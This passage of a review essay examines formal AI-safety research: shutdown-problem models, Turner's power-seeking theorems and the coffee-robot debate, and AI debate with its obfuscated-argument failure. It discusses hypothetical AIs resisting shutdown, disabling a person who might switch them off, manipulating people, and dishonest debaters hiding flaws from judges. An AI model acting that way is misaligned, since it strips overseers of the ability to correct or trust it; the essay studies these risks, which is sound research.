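*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that builds on this idea. They trained small agents to collect coins on a grid, where stepping on a button makes the game last longer. They scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent makes every possible game length equally likely. Usefulness is the share of the available coins the agent collects, given how long the game lasts. The agents learned to score close to the maximum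 on both.

Thorstad objected that an agent can get a perfect score under this definition of usefulness and still collect far less than an ordinary agent. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 101. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 101. A perfectly neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 51, but its usefulness score is perfect. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long game. Cullen and colleagues acknowledged that their measure isn't what people normally mean by usefulness.

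Thorstad compared the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons, "Either I'll go to jail or I won't, and in both cases I'd rather have kept my money." The tax dodger mistakenly treats jail as settled, when paying would make it less likely. The agent makes the same mistake about how long it will run, which its own actions affect.

The agent in the 2015 paper made a related mistake, and its mechanical arm is also a problem for these measures. Suppose an agent that is still running when a coin lands gets 10 for heads and nothing for tails, and half of all agents shut down before then. If the shutdowns are unrelated to the coin, the surviving agents average 10 for heads and 0 for tails, or 5 overall. If an arm shuts an agent down whenever the coin is about to land tails, the survivors average 10. Both groups are perfectly neutral, but the agents with arms score higher on usefulness, and this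 difference can't show up in a grid with fixed coins.

Thorstad also challenged the first theorem, which assumes that the agent cares about the consequences of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. Similarly, an AI that would rather keep running might still stop when asked. The request is evidence that carrying on is dangerous, as in the off-switch game, and an AI that respects people's wishes would also mind ignoring it.

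This is a good objection to using the theorem as evidence that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, which is the use Thorstad was criticizing. It is less helpful to designers because it relies on the AI caring about people's wishes. Carey's faulty robot shows why designers want a switch that works when that care has gone wrong. Thornley also argued that training an agent to dislike tampering with its button would be hard.

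In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson proposed a different solution, an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Soares and colleagues had warned that an AI with a reason to cause its own shutdown might manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson argued that developers could overcome this problem, and that such an AI could act as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two main lines of work. It models shutdown as a game between a person and an AI, and argues that the AI needs uncertainty, incomplete preferences, and utilities that rank some things above any amount of others.

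Tests can show whether trained language models resist shutdown in particular situations, but they cannot yet show whether any of these formal models describes the cause.

### What the chain of models achieved

The chain does well on the first of the three questions because somebody could write down and check how each model failed.

The mathematics was only partly responsible for finding the failures. Armstrong worried about self-improving AIs five years before the theorem about bulldozers, and the AI that drugs people contains the main idea of Carey's example. It is obvious without a theorem that a toddler shouldn't control an off switch. The calculations contributed most where intuition is wrong or gives no answer. It would be hard to guess that a better-informed person can make an assistant ask *less* often, or that an AI would accept unlimited damage to save any amount at all. Neth's distinction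 between learning and obeying is easy to state in words, but he found it by comparing a theorem with the rules of the game it was supposed to explain.

Later researchers used the earlier failures. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the known utility function with an uncertain one, and pointed out that this gives the robot a reason to accept shutdown, whereas the 2015 design could at best make it indifferent. Carey removed an assumption from the Hadfield-Menell game, as did Garber's group. Thornley generalized the 2015 theorems and used the result to choose which condition to give up.

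It is less clear that the later models answer the original question better. A decade after Yudkowsky called the failure of utility indifference conceptual progress, nobody has a design that meets all five requirements without assumptions that a real AI might violate. Part of the apparent progress also comes from dropping requirements. The requirement that an AI build only machines that obey shutdown commands caused the most trouble in 2015, but it is absent from the off-switch game, which ends after one decision. Thornley's version of the problem also leaves it out, as he acknowledges.

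## The power-seeking theorems

If staying on helps an AI do its task, then money, computers and influence usually help too, whatever the task is. In 2008 Steve Omohundro conjectured that very capable AIs would therefore try to gain power, and people debated this informally for about a decade. Alexander Turner then turned the conjecture into theorems, but a few years later he told readers that the theorems had little to do with alignment.

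### An argument about coffee

In 2019 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the online argument that followed.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered them with a toy model. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose coffee is worth 1 and the person interferes 1% of the time. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.99 and pressing it is worth 1, so the robot presses it. It would do so for any chance of interference above zero, even without emotions or a survival instinct.

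LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a machine without adding safeguards to its objective. If harming a person subtracts 10 from the robot's reward, pressing the button is worth −9. Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If they destroy the robot 2% of the time before it gets the coffee, pressing is worth 0.98, which is less than 0.99. Both replies are correct, but about different problems from Russell's. Russell made this point by asking Zador whether 2 + 2 stops being 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador instead compared the killer robot to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, a valid but unlikely solution. Russell had shown that a dangerous case exists, and Zador was disputing how common such cases are.

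They also disagreed about what to conclude from real examples. LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, which he took as evidence that companies can correct a bad objective. Russell took it as evidence that they choose bad objectives in the first place. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, tried to summarize the dispute by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

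Turner later complained, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, that nobody in the exchange had identified the right question. In his view, they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an AI learns to seek it, given an environment and some beliefs about the AI's objective.

### Counting final states

Russell's toy is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. For each state and action, it specifies the probability of moving to each other state, and these probabilities don't depend on how the agent got there. Each state also has a reward, *R*. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that maximizes

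$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

where *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on are the states the agent passes through. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is ½, a reward one step away counts half as much as one now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. As γ approaches 1, only the average reward over the long run matters.

Turner fixed everything except the rewards and asked what optimal policies have in common as the rewards vary. Suppose an AI can shut down for good, or stay on and then settle permanently into one of three jobs. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four final states. A patient AI goes to the state with reward 4, which is shutdown in 6 of the assignments and a job in the other 18. So staying on is optimal for three quarters of the assignments, though none of them rewards survival itself.

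The proof of the general result uses swaps. Whenever an assignment makes shutting down best, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and job A makes staying on best. The same is true of B and C, so every assignment that favours shutdown has three counterparts that favour staying on.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and four co-authors also defined power itself, as an agent's average ability to achieve goals:

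$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

*V*\* is the largest total the agent can obtain from state *s* if its reward function is *R*. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5. A state that offers a choice of three jobs has a power of 0.75, because the largest of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1).

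The definitions of power and optimality don't imply that optimal agents seek power. Imagine a traveller who is equally likely to want to visit any of three towns. A road leads straight to two of them. An airport has flights to all three, but flying to the first two is a detour. The airport gives the traveller more power than the road (0.75 against about 0.67), but going there is best only one time in three. Turner and his co-authors gave an abstract environment with these numbers. Turner had to accept that the link between power and optimality doesn't hold in general, and looked for conditions under which it does.

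### What the theorem requires

The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent always knows which state it is in and maximizes its average reward over unlimited time. Under any fixed policy, the agent ends up spending some share of its time in each state. A long-run outcome is a list of these shares. "All the time in job A" is one, and "half in A and half in B" would be another if the agent could alternate.

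Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can bring about from its present state. The theorem has two conditions:

- Some exchange of states in pairs, which may leave other states where they are, turns every outcome in *D*′ into an outcome in *D*.
- The outcomes in *D* and *D*′ have no states in common with any other outcome that could be the single best one under some reward function.

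If both hold, then

$$P(D \text{ contains an optimal outcome}) \;\ge_{\text{most}}\; P(D' \text{ contains an optimal outcome})$$

The word "most" has a technical meaning here. For any beliefs about the agent's rewards, consider every variant produced by rearranging which states receive which rewards. The inequality means that at least as many of these variants favour *D* as favour *D*′. If *D* also contains an outcome that is not a copy of anything in *D*′ and could be the single best, the reverse inequality is false.

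In the example, *D*′ contains only shutdown and *D* contains the three jobs. Exchanging shutdown with job A meets the first condition, and the second holds because there are no other outcomes. The theorem alone guarantees only that staying on at least ties with shutdown. Counting all three swaps gives the figure of 18 out of 24. The 2021 paper left open whether an environment with a million suitable swaps must have a stronger tendency than one with a single swap.

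An earlier version of the theorems assumed that the rewards of all states were independent draws from the same distribution. Turner admitted that this was unrealistic, and the later proofs don't need the assumption.

A corollary deals with shutdown. If an agent could stay forever in either of two states, then for most reward functions it won't end up in a given one of them, or could do at least as well elsewhere. Shutdown is such a state, because a machine that is shut down stays that way, so most optimal agents avoid it. Turner and his co-authors applied this to the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but not its scoring. Being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible outcomes, so most ways of scoring the game make it optimal to avoid the ghost. The corollary doesn't cover what the agent does along the way, so a robot that tends not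 to stay forever in the middle of a room may still walk through it.

### Where the old disagreements went

Reading the 2019 argument after the theorem makes it easier to identify the premises each side disputed. LeCun's safeguards concern which rewards designers choose. The theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards once, including absurd ones, but designers don't pick among them at random. If they nearly always pick one of the 6 assignments that favour shutdown, the other 18 hardly matter. Turner and his co-authors conceded this in a footnote and again in their discussion, though they added that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage dangerous power-seeking. Russell's remark about Facebook is then evidence about how often designers choose the wrong rewards.

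The meaning of "most" is also clearer than it used to be. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the work, describes a tic-tac-toe position in which five moves end the game at once and a sixth leads to five further endings. With random rewards, the sixth move is best half the time, and each of the others is best 10% of the time. An optimal player is therefore more likely to prolong the game than to make any other single move, but is just as likely to end it at once.

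The theorems also depend, less obviously, on how the modeller divides the world into states. Turner treated shutdown as one final state. But an AI might care about what it leaves behind. If it could arrange the world in three different ways before switching itself off, shutdown would lead to three outcomes, as many as staying on, and there would be no tendency to stay on. A similar result holds for a chatbot whose reward can depend on every word of a never-ending conversation. Every reply leaves equally many possible continuations, so optimal policies don't favour any kind of reply. The tendency to seek power can reappear if the model also includes the chatbot's computers and the people who run them. Turner suspected that goals chosen at random from all possible preferences over complete histories of the universe might not lead to power-seeking.

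This precision is fairly useful. Russell's example left no room for Zador's intuition that killer robots are an unlikely solution, but the theorems let us state it as a claim about the environment and about which rewards are likely. But none of these premises is easier to settle than before. It is as uncertain as it was in 2019 whether designers will choose safe objectives for a superhuman machine.

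### Agents that aren't optimal

In an exchange with Turner, Richard Ngo asked whether a real AI would behave optimally at all, a question Zador and LeCun had not raised. He argued that an optimal policy in anything like the real world is impossibly complex, and that studying one is misleading, just as a cheat sheet is misleading about its user's skill. Turner defended his model as a first simplification that he could correct later.

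Turner later corrected it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which he wrote with Tadepalli, replaced optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. An agent that *minimizes* reward has this property. In the example with three jobs, it goes to the final state with reward 1, which is again one of the jobs in 18 cases out of 24. An agent that looks at two of the four final states at random and takes the better one also stays on three quarters of the time, averaged over the assignments. Agents that settle for a good enough outcome are retargetable too.

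So the result turned out not to depend on optimality, which had looked like the strongest assumption in the original theorem. That is a real discovery, and it came from the mathematics. It also makes the result look less like a fact about intelligence, since an agent that picks a final state at random also stays on 75% of the time. The result depends instead on how many outcomes involve staying on and how many involve shutting down, and on the assumption that the agent is equally likely to target any of them. One critic objected that this describes a collection of agents with different settings. A particular trained agent has only one setting, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

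In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect the theorems to training. They assumed that a trained agent learns some goal for which its behaviour in training was optimal, and considered all such goals. In situations that never came up in training, different actions can be optimal under different goals in this set. They showed that, under this assumption, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where shutting down is an option.

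By then Turner had come to reject such assumptions, and he had an experiment to cite. He and his collaborators had studied a neural network that guided a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In new mazes, the network tended to head for the top right and look for cheese once it was there. Turner had predicted this from an informal idea, that training strengthens habits associated with past rewards. One would not expect such sensible behavior if the network's goal were drawn at random from all those that fit the training. Countless strange goals fit it, such as "find the cheese if it is at the top right, but in all other mazes go to the bottom left".

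Krakovna replied that the assumption was only supposed to predict power-seeking, not the rest of the agent's behavior. Turner agreed that power-seeking followed from the assumption but thought the assumption was improbable. Another participant objected that one can tell when a formal claim is wrong, whereas words like "motivations" are too vague to test. Turner answered that people can grade a prediction even if the ideas that led to it are informal. He was right in this case, because the informal idea had led to a risky prediction and the formal one had led to hardly any.

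The maze experiment tested what networks learn, not whether they seek power. To test the theorems directly, researchers would train the same kind of system many times, shuffle the rewards among the outcomes between runs, and count how many of the systems avoid shutdown. A test in which one language model interferes with its own shutdown is only one run with one set of rewards.

### From options to catastrophe

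Philosophers have mostly criticized what people infer from the theorems. J. Dmitri Gallow separated the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. Gallow also found that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased toward choices that leave them more options later, as Turner's work would suggest, but thought this only weakly supports predictions of catastrophe.

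A defender could reply that the bias can be strong. If there are 999 final states besides shutdown, and all 1,000 are equally likely to be the best, shutdown is best in 1 case out of 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the reply relies on the same two premises as before, that goals are effectively shuffled and that the modeller has divided up the outcomes in the right way.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examined how much Turner's theorems, the one by Krakovna and Kramar, and an earlier one from MIRI about resources bear on the chance that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. The gap between the theorems and that threat is large. In Turner's technical sense, a robot that walks around a vase seeks more power than one that breaks it, because breaking the vase removes options. This is not what people who worry about power-seeking AI have in mind. Turner and his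 co-authors conjectured that patient optimal agents would collect resources at the expense of others, but they also wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking power in their sense takes it away from anyone else.

### What Turner came to think

The 2021 paper treats the reward function as a description of what a trained agent is trying to get. This premise was not among the theorem's conditions, and Turner eventually rejected it, arguing in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it is usually wrong. During training, a reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it. If a robot gets a reward when it picks up trash, it may become better at recognizing trash and more inclined to go toward it. This process does not require the robot to want the reward or to maximize any single quantity.

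The theorem survives this objection because its proof doesn't depend on training, so *R* can stand for whatever the agent pursues. But then we can no longer infer *R* from the rewards that designers write down, and there is little reason to think that training picks it from a shuffled list. Turner's revisions reflect this change. The abstract published in 2021 refers to AIs pursuing "the objectives we specify for them", which became "their objectives" in the later abstract. A later version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* also has a footnote stating the assumption that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. According to the footnote, this is roughly true of a chess program rewarded only for winning, but untrue in some other cases.

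In May 2023 Turner added a notice to the top of his informal account, calling it beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He called its picture of reward "cripplingly unrealistic" and warned that reading it would probably harm people's intuitions. He wrote elsewhere that he regretted each of the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both papers. He also wrote that his failure to listen in the exchange with Ngo had been a serious error. But he remained proud of the first paper as a piece of work, and he thought the sequel had some chance of applying to realistic agents.

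Turner's regret shouldn't decide the matter by itself, because researchers can be too hard on their old work, and he had a rival theory to promote when he wrote the notice. But his reasons are specific and bear directly on the three questions. Work on the theorems did lead to the discoveries that the optimal action isn't always the one that gives the most power, and that the power-seeking results require neither independent rewards nor optimal behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli built a more general theory on these discoveries. The discovery about reward, which mattered most for alignment, came instead from thinking about how training works. Ngo had argued much of the case against optimal policies in plain conversation, and the theorems had given Turner a reason to resist it.

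Shimi's doubts show that a reader of the formal work could notice this weak point, but Turner took longer to see it. Turner's later research on mazes is arguably the better successor because it examines what a trained network pursues, but it doesn't use the theorems.

### More authority than it had earned

The 2021 paper ends by warning that its results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AIs will seek power. Turner was less careful elsewhere. His informal account concludes that avoiding shutdown is useful for most goals in *any* MDP that represents a real task and contains a shutdown state, but it does not address how to represent shutdown. He went further in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022), writing that since most possible goals conflict with ours, his theorems suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". The 2021 paper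 had warned against this step from "most goals" to "very probably" in its footnote about rearrangements.

Others took the same step. The TDS podcast's *Will powerful AIs tend to seek power?* introduced an interview with Turner by telling listeners to expect power-seeking from highly capable systems by default. It mentioned that the paper had been a spotlight at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and welcomed a more "robust and quantitative language" for AI failures, so a listener would reasonably conclude that someone had calculated the danger.

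The theorems' precision gave their conclusion more authority than it deserved. Omohundro's conjecture may still be right, and Russell's coffee robot argument does not depend on a theorem. But the theorems moved many readers from "this could happen" to "mathematicians have shown that this is likely", without providing evidence that it was likely for any system anyone had trained. The explicit conditions limited the damage, because critics could work out which claims to withdraw. They could not do this for the premise about reward until Turner wrote it down, by which time the paper's title had been circulating for years.

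## AI debate: a theorem corrected by experiments with people

Nobody has tested the power-seeking theorems directly, but researchers began testing the theory of AI debate on people about a year after its publication. Developers train AI systems partly by asking people to judge answers, which stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping the judge by having two AI systems argue.

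Two AI systems each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person judges which of them gave the most useful true information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. In one example, the systems, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Even a judge who knew nothing about passports can now choose better than before. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

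### A judge who checks one number

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is 6, but Alice claims 7. The rules require her to say how many of the 7 are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

- Alice claims 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Bob picks the second half, which really contains two (11 and 13).
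- She claims 1 from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16. Bob picks 13 to 16, where the only prime is 13.
- She claims 1 from 13 to 14 and 1 from 15 to 16. Bob picks 15 to 16.
- She claims that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. Bob picks 15.

The judge works out that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses. The full tree of claims ends in 16 leaves, but the judge checks only one and does a few additions. Bob could have followed the extra prime down the tree wherever Alice had put it. A debate over a range up to a billion would take only about 30 rounds.

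Irving and his colleagues proved a general version of this. They replaced the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice wins on question *q* if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

In words, she can open with a statement *x*₀ and then respond to whatever Bob says at each turn so that *H* decides in her favour. Every problem in the class PSPACE can take this form, which is a textbook result. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. So if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any of these problems.

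To play perfectly in the example, Bob has to know the true count in each half. For a range up to 2²⁰⁰, the judge still needs only about 200 rounds, but the fastest counting method that Irving and his colleagues knew of takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. They stated that they were giving the debaters unlimited computing power, and they called the result an analogy.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of each image. With pixels chosen at random, it classified 59.4% of the images correctly. In the debates, one player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't falsify. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. With four pixels, the two figures were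 48.2% and 85.2%. The honest player won less often (74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four) when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance.

This experiment could hardly have revealed the problem that came later, because its players came close to the perfect play that the theorem assumes. They were search programs with full access to the judge, and they simulated 10,000 continuations before each move of a game that lasted at most six moves.

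### People arguing about physics

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates with people as both debaters and the judge. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Debaters who understood physics well stood in for highly capable AI systems, and the judges knew less than they did. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes of reading. It set this high standard because honesty has a systematic advantage in the theory, and a small statistical gain wouldn't have been evidence of one.

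The first debates, which used free text, worked badly. Workers hired online rushed their judgments, but even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour were unreliable. Dishonest debaters evaded questions by pretending not to understand them or by asking another question in reply. So the team adopted a structure much like the theorem's. Debaters broke their arguments into separate claims, each round dealt with one disputed claim from the round before, and the judge ruled only on the last and narrowest claim.

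Liars then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill. If it includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The liar chose whichever meaning protected the step under attack. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment of the original statement. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that would protect that step. In debates between people, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can answer in place of the copy.

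Cross-examination also strengthens the theorem, because it lets perfect debaters settle every problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. Up to this point, experiment and theory were improving together.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes found the next problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets reach equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual-motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle (a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster) to argue that one jet reaches farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, so she had no step to attack when she argued the honest side.

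By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had a general recipe for such arguments, and as far as they could tell it worked for every physics question they were studying. In its logical form, a liar who wants to defend a false claim *F* picks some statement *A* that both debaters consider 50% likely, and argues:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together these imply *F*. Since *F* is false, exactly one of them is false (the first if *A* is false, the second if *A* is true), but neither debater knows which. The liar can defend each statement with another pair, chosen so that only one of the four is false. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 statements is false. An honest debater who has to guess which branch to follow will almost certainly end up at a true statement, and the judge will side with the liar.

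Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments. Judges can't simply distrust every long argument that would collapse if a single step were wrong, because honest arguments can have the same structure. When the team wrote out honest arguments for some of its physics questions, two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree filled in. A liar can attack such an argument by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge then hears one debater say that a flaw is unlikely and the other say that it is likely. Checking a few steps is unlikely to settle the dispute, because almost every step in a dishonest argument is correct too.

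The theorem assumes that the honest debater has enough computing power to find any error, and that assumption fails here. Barnes and Christiano also worked out what remains of the theorem without it. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. These are roughly the conclusions with a proof that is short enough for the debaters to write out in full and that the judge can check quickly using random choices. Debate then achieves little more than writing out the proof would.

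This assumption had been in the 2018 paper from the start, and Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that Irving and others had raised the general worry several years earlier. Their new finding was that people could often construct these arguments in ordinary language, about ordinary physics, and make them hard to tell from honest play. Before that, a reader could reasonably have treated unlimited computing power as a harmless idealization, like the restriction to two actions in the 2015 shutdown model. The experiments gave strong evidence that the conclusion depended on it.

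### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed new rules for debaters with limited computing power. They proved that the honest side can win in polynomial time even if the liar has unlimited time. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the computation is. If an AI drafts a legal contract, a person would need to look at only a small, fixed number of sentences to give feedback on the whole document. Some of their protocols also allow human judgments to vary at random, whereas the 2018 scheme for checking a long simulation step by step worked only if nothing in it was random.

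The new condition requires an AI to be able to write out all its reasoning in steps a person could check. An opponent who can read every step doesn't have to guess which branch contains the flaw. This avoids obfuscated arguments but loses the advantage of the prime-counting debate, which took so little work because Alice never had to list all her claims.

An expert's reasoning can also be much shorter than any version a layperson could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-readable version may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. If the readable version needs the cube of the original number of steps, for example, a computation of 10,000 steps becomes one of a trillion. Barnes faced a small version of this difficulty with the two jets of water, when her quick reason for being certain of the answer did not help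 her find the faulty step.

### Making the other side find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to exploring one branch at a time but changes who has to find an error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from that subclaim until a person judges the last claim. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and loses if she gets it wrong.

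Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. On average she gets

$$0.75 \times 0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0$$

Saying that 75% is too high also gets her nothing on average. So Bob can reject the conclusion without knowing where the flaw is.

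This could let a dishonest Bob reject an honest Alice's true conclusion by spreading small doubts over many true subclaims. The theorem therefore needs a second condition, called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority finding has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 100, so the conclusion could be certain to be false even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

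Brown-Cohen and his colleagues proved that an honest Alice does well against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim in it. They also proved that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low whether or not her argument is stable. Their protocol therefore errs towards rejecting true conclusions. It can reject a correct mathematical proof because one wrong step would invalidate it. They suggested leaving such proofs to proof-checking software. The guarantees concern rewards averaged over many debates, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question.

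The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's. That is generous by practical standards, because the proven bound on his effort includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied that she was very impressed by the mathematics but found the paper's title a bit misleading, and she didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. In her view, it was always possible to be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was accepting honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones, and the stability condition excludes many of those. Her criticism of the title is fair, though a proof that covers stable arguments is still more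 than anyone had in 2020. It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have found some if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

### Debates between language models

Most later experiments have used language models as debaters, and often as judges too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes several from 2023 and 2024, in which human and AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single AI adviser that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a less encouraging 2025 comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but every method did worse as the stronger system improved.

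A judge may also already know the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments that accounted for judges' earlier beliefs. Debate helped people correct themselves, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40% accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068).

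These experiments test whether judges are good enough to benefit from debate, which Irving and his colleagues said in 2018 was an empirical question. They can't test the PSPACE theorem, since no language model plays perfectly. They are also weak tests for obfuscated arguments, because a debater has to try to construct one on a question where the flaw is hard to find. A gain of a few percentage points could also hide many debates lost to such arguments. Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges and very reliable answers, not merely a statistically significant improvement over a baseline.

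Researchers could test the newer theory more directly by measuring how often stable arguments exist. Jacob Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses a certain theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the book. A liar could present a different but valid proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it isn't obvious what independent evidence could settle that. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues also recommend training the estimator several times as often as the prover, because their proof assumes that Bob has adapted to Alice's current strategy.

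### Who found which mistake

Researchers could discover the agent that builds a mechanical arm by working through the equations for the shutdown problem. They couldn't have found the fault in the 2018 debate theorem that way, because the theorem is true. It assumes debaters who can find every error, and experiments with people who couldn't do so showed how much the result depended on that assumption. These counterexamples came from arguments that people had actually tried to answer, unlike the failure stories that Christiano later told about training methods.

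The theorem still contributed to the discovery, because it gave the team a reason to narrow each debate to a single claim and to treat an unreliable judge as a sign that something was wrong with the rules. Lawyers have probably always known that an advocate can bury a mistake in a long argument, but knowing that isn't enough to work out whether different rules would help. The formal model also helped afterwards, because Barnes and Christiano could use it to state what bounded debaters lose, and later researchers could prove that particular rules work under particular conditions. The work on debate does better than the work on shutdown on the third of the report's three questions, since both repairs address the exposed assumption and keep the original aim of supervising a stronger system. They do so only for arguments that an AI can write out in full or make stable.

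The prover-estimator paper also contained a mistake that experiments would have been unlikely to find. An early version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others), which made its main theorem wrong. Three co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. If debaters trained under the faulty version had performed badly, the cause could just as easily have been the models, the judges or the training.

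## What formal work costs and what else the effort could buy

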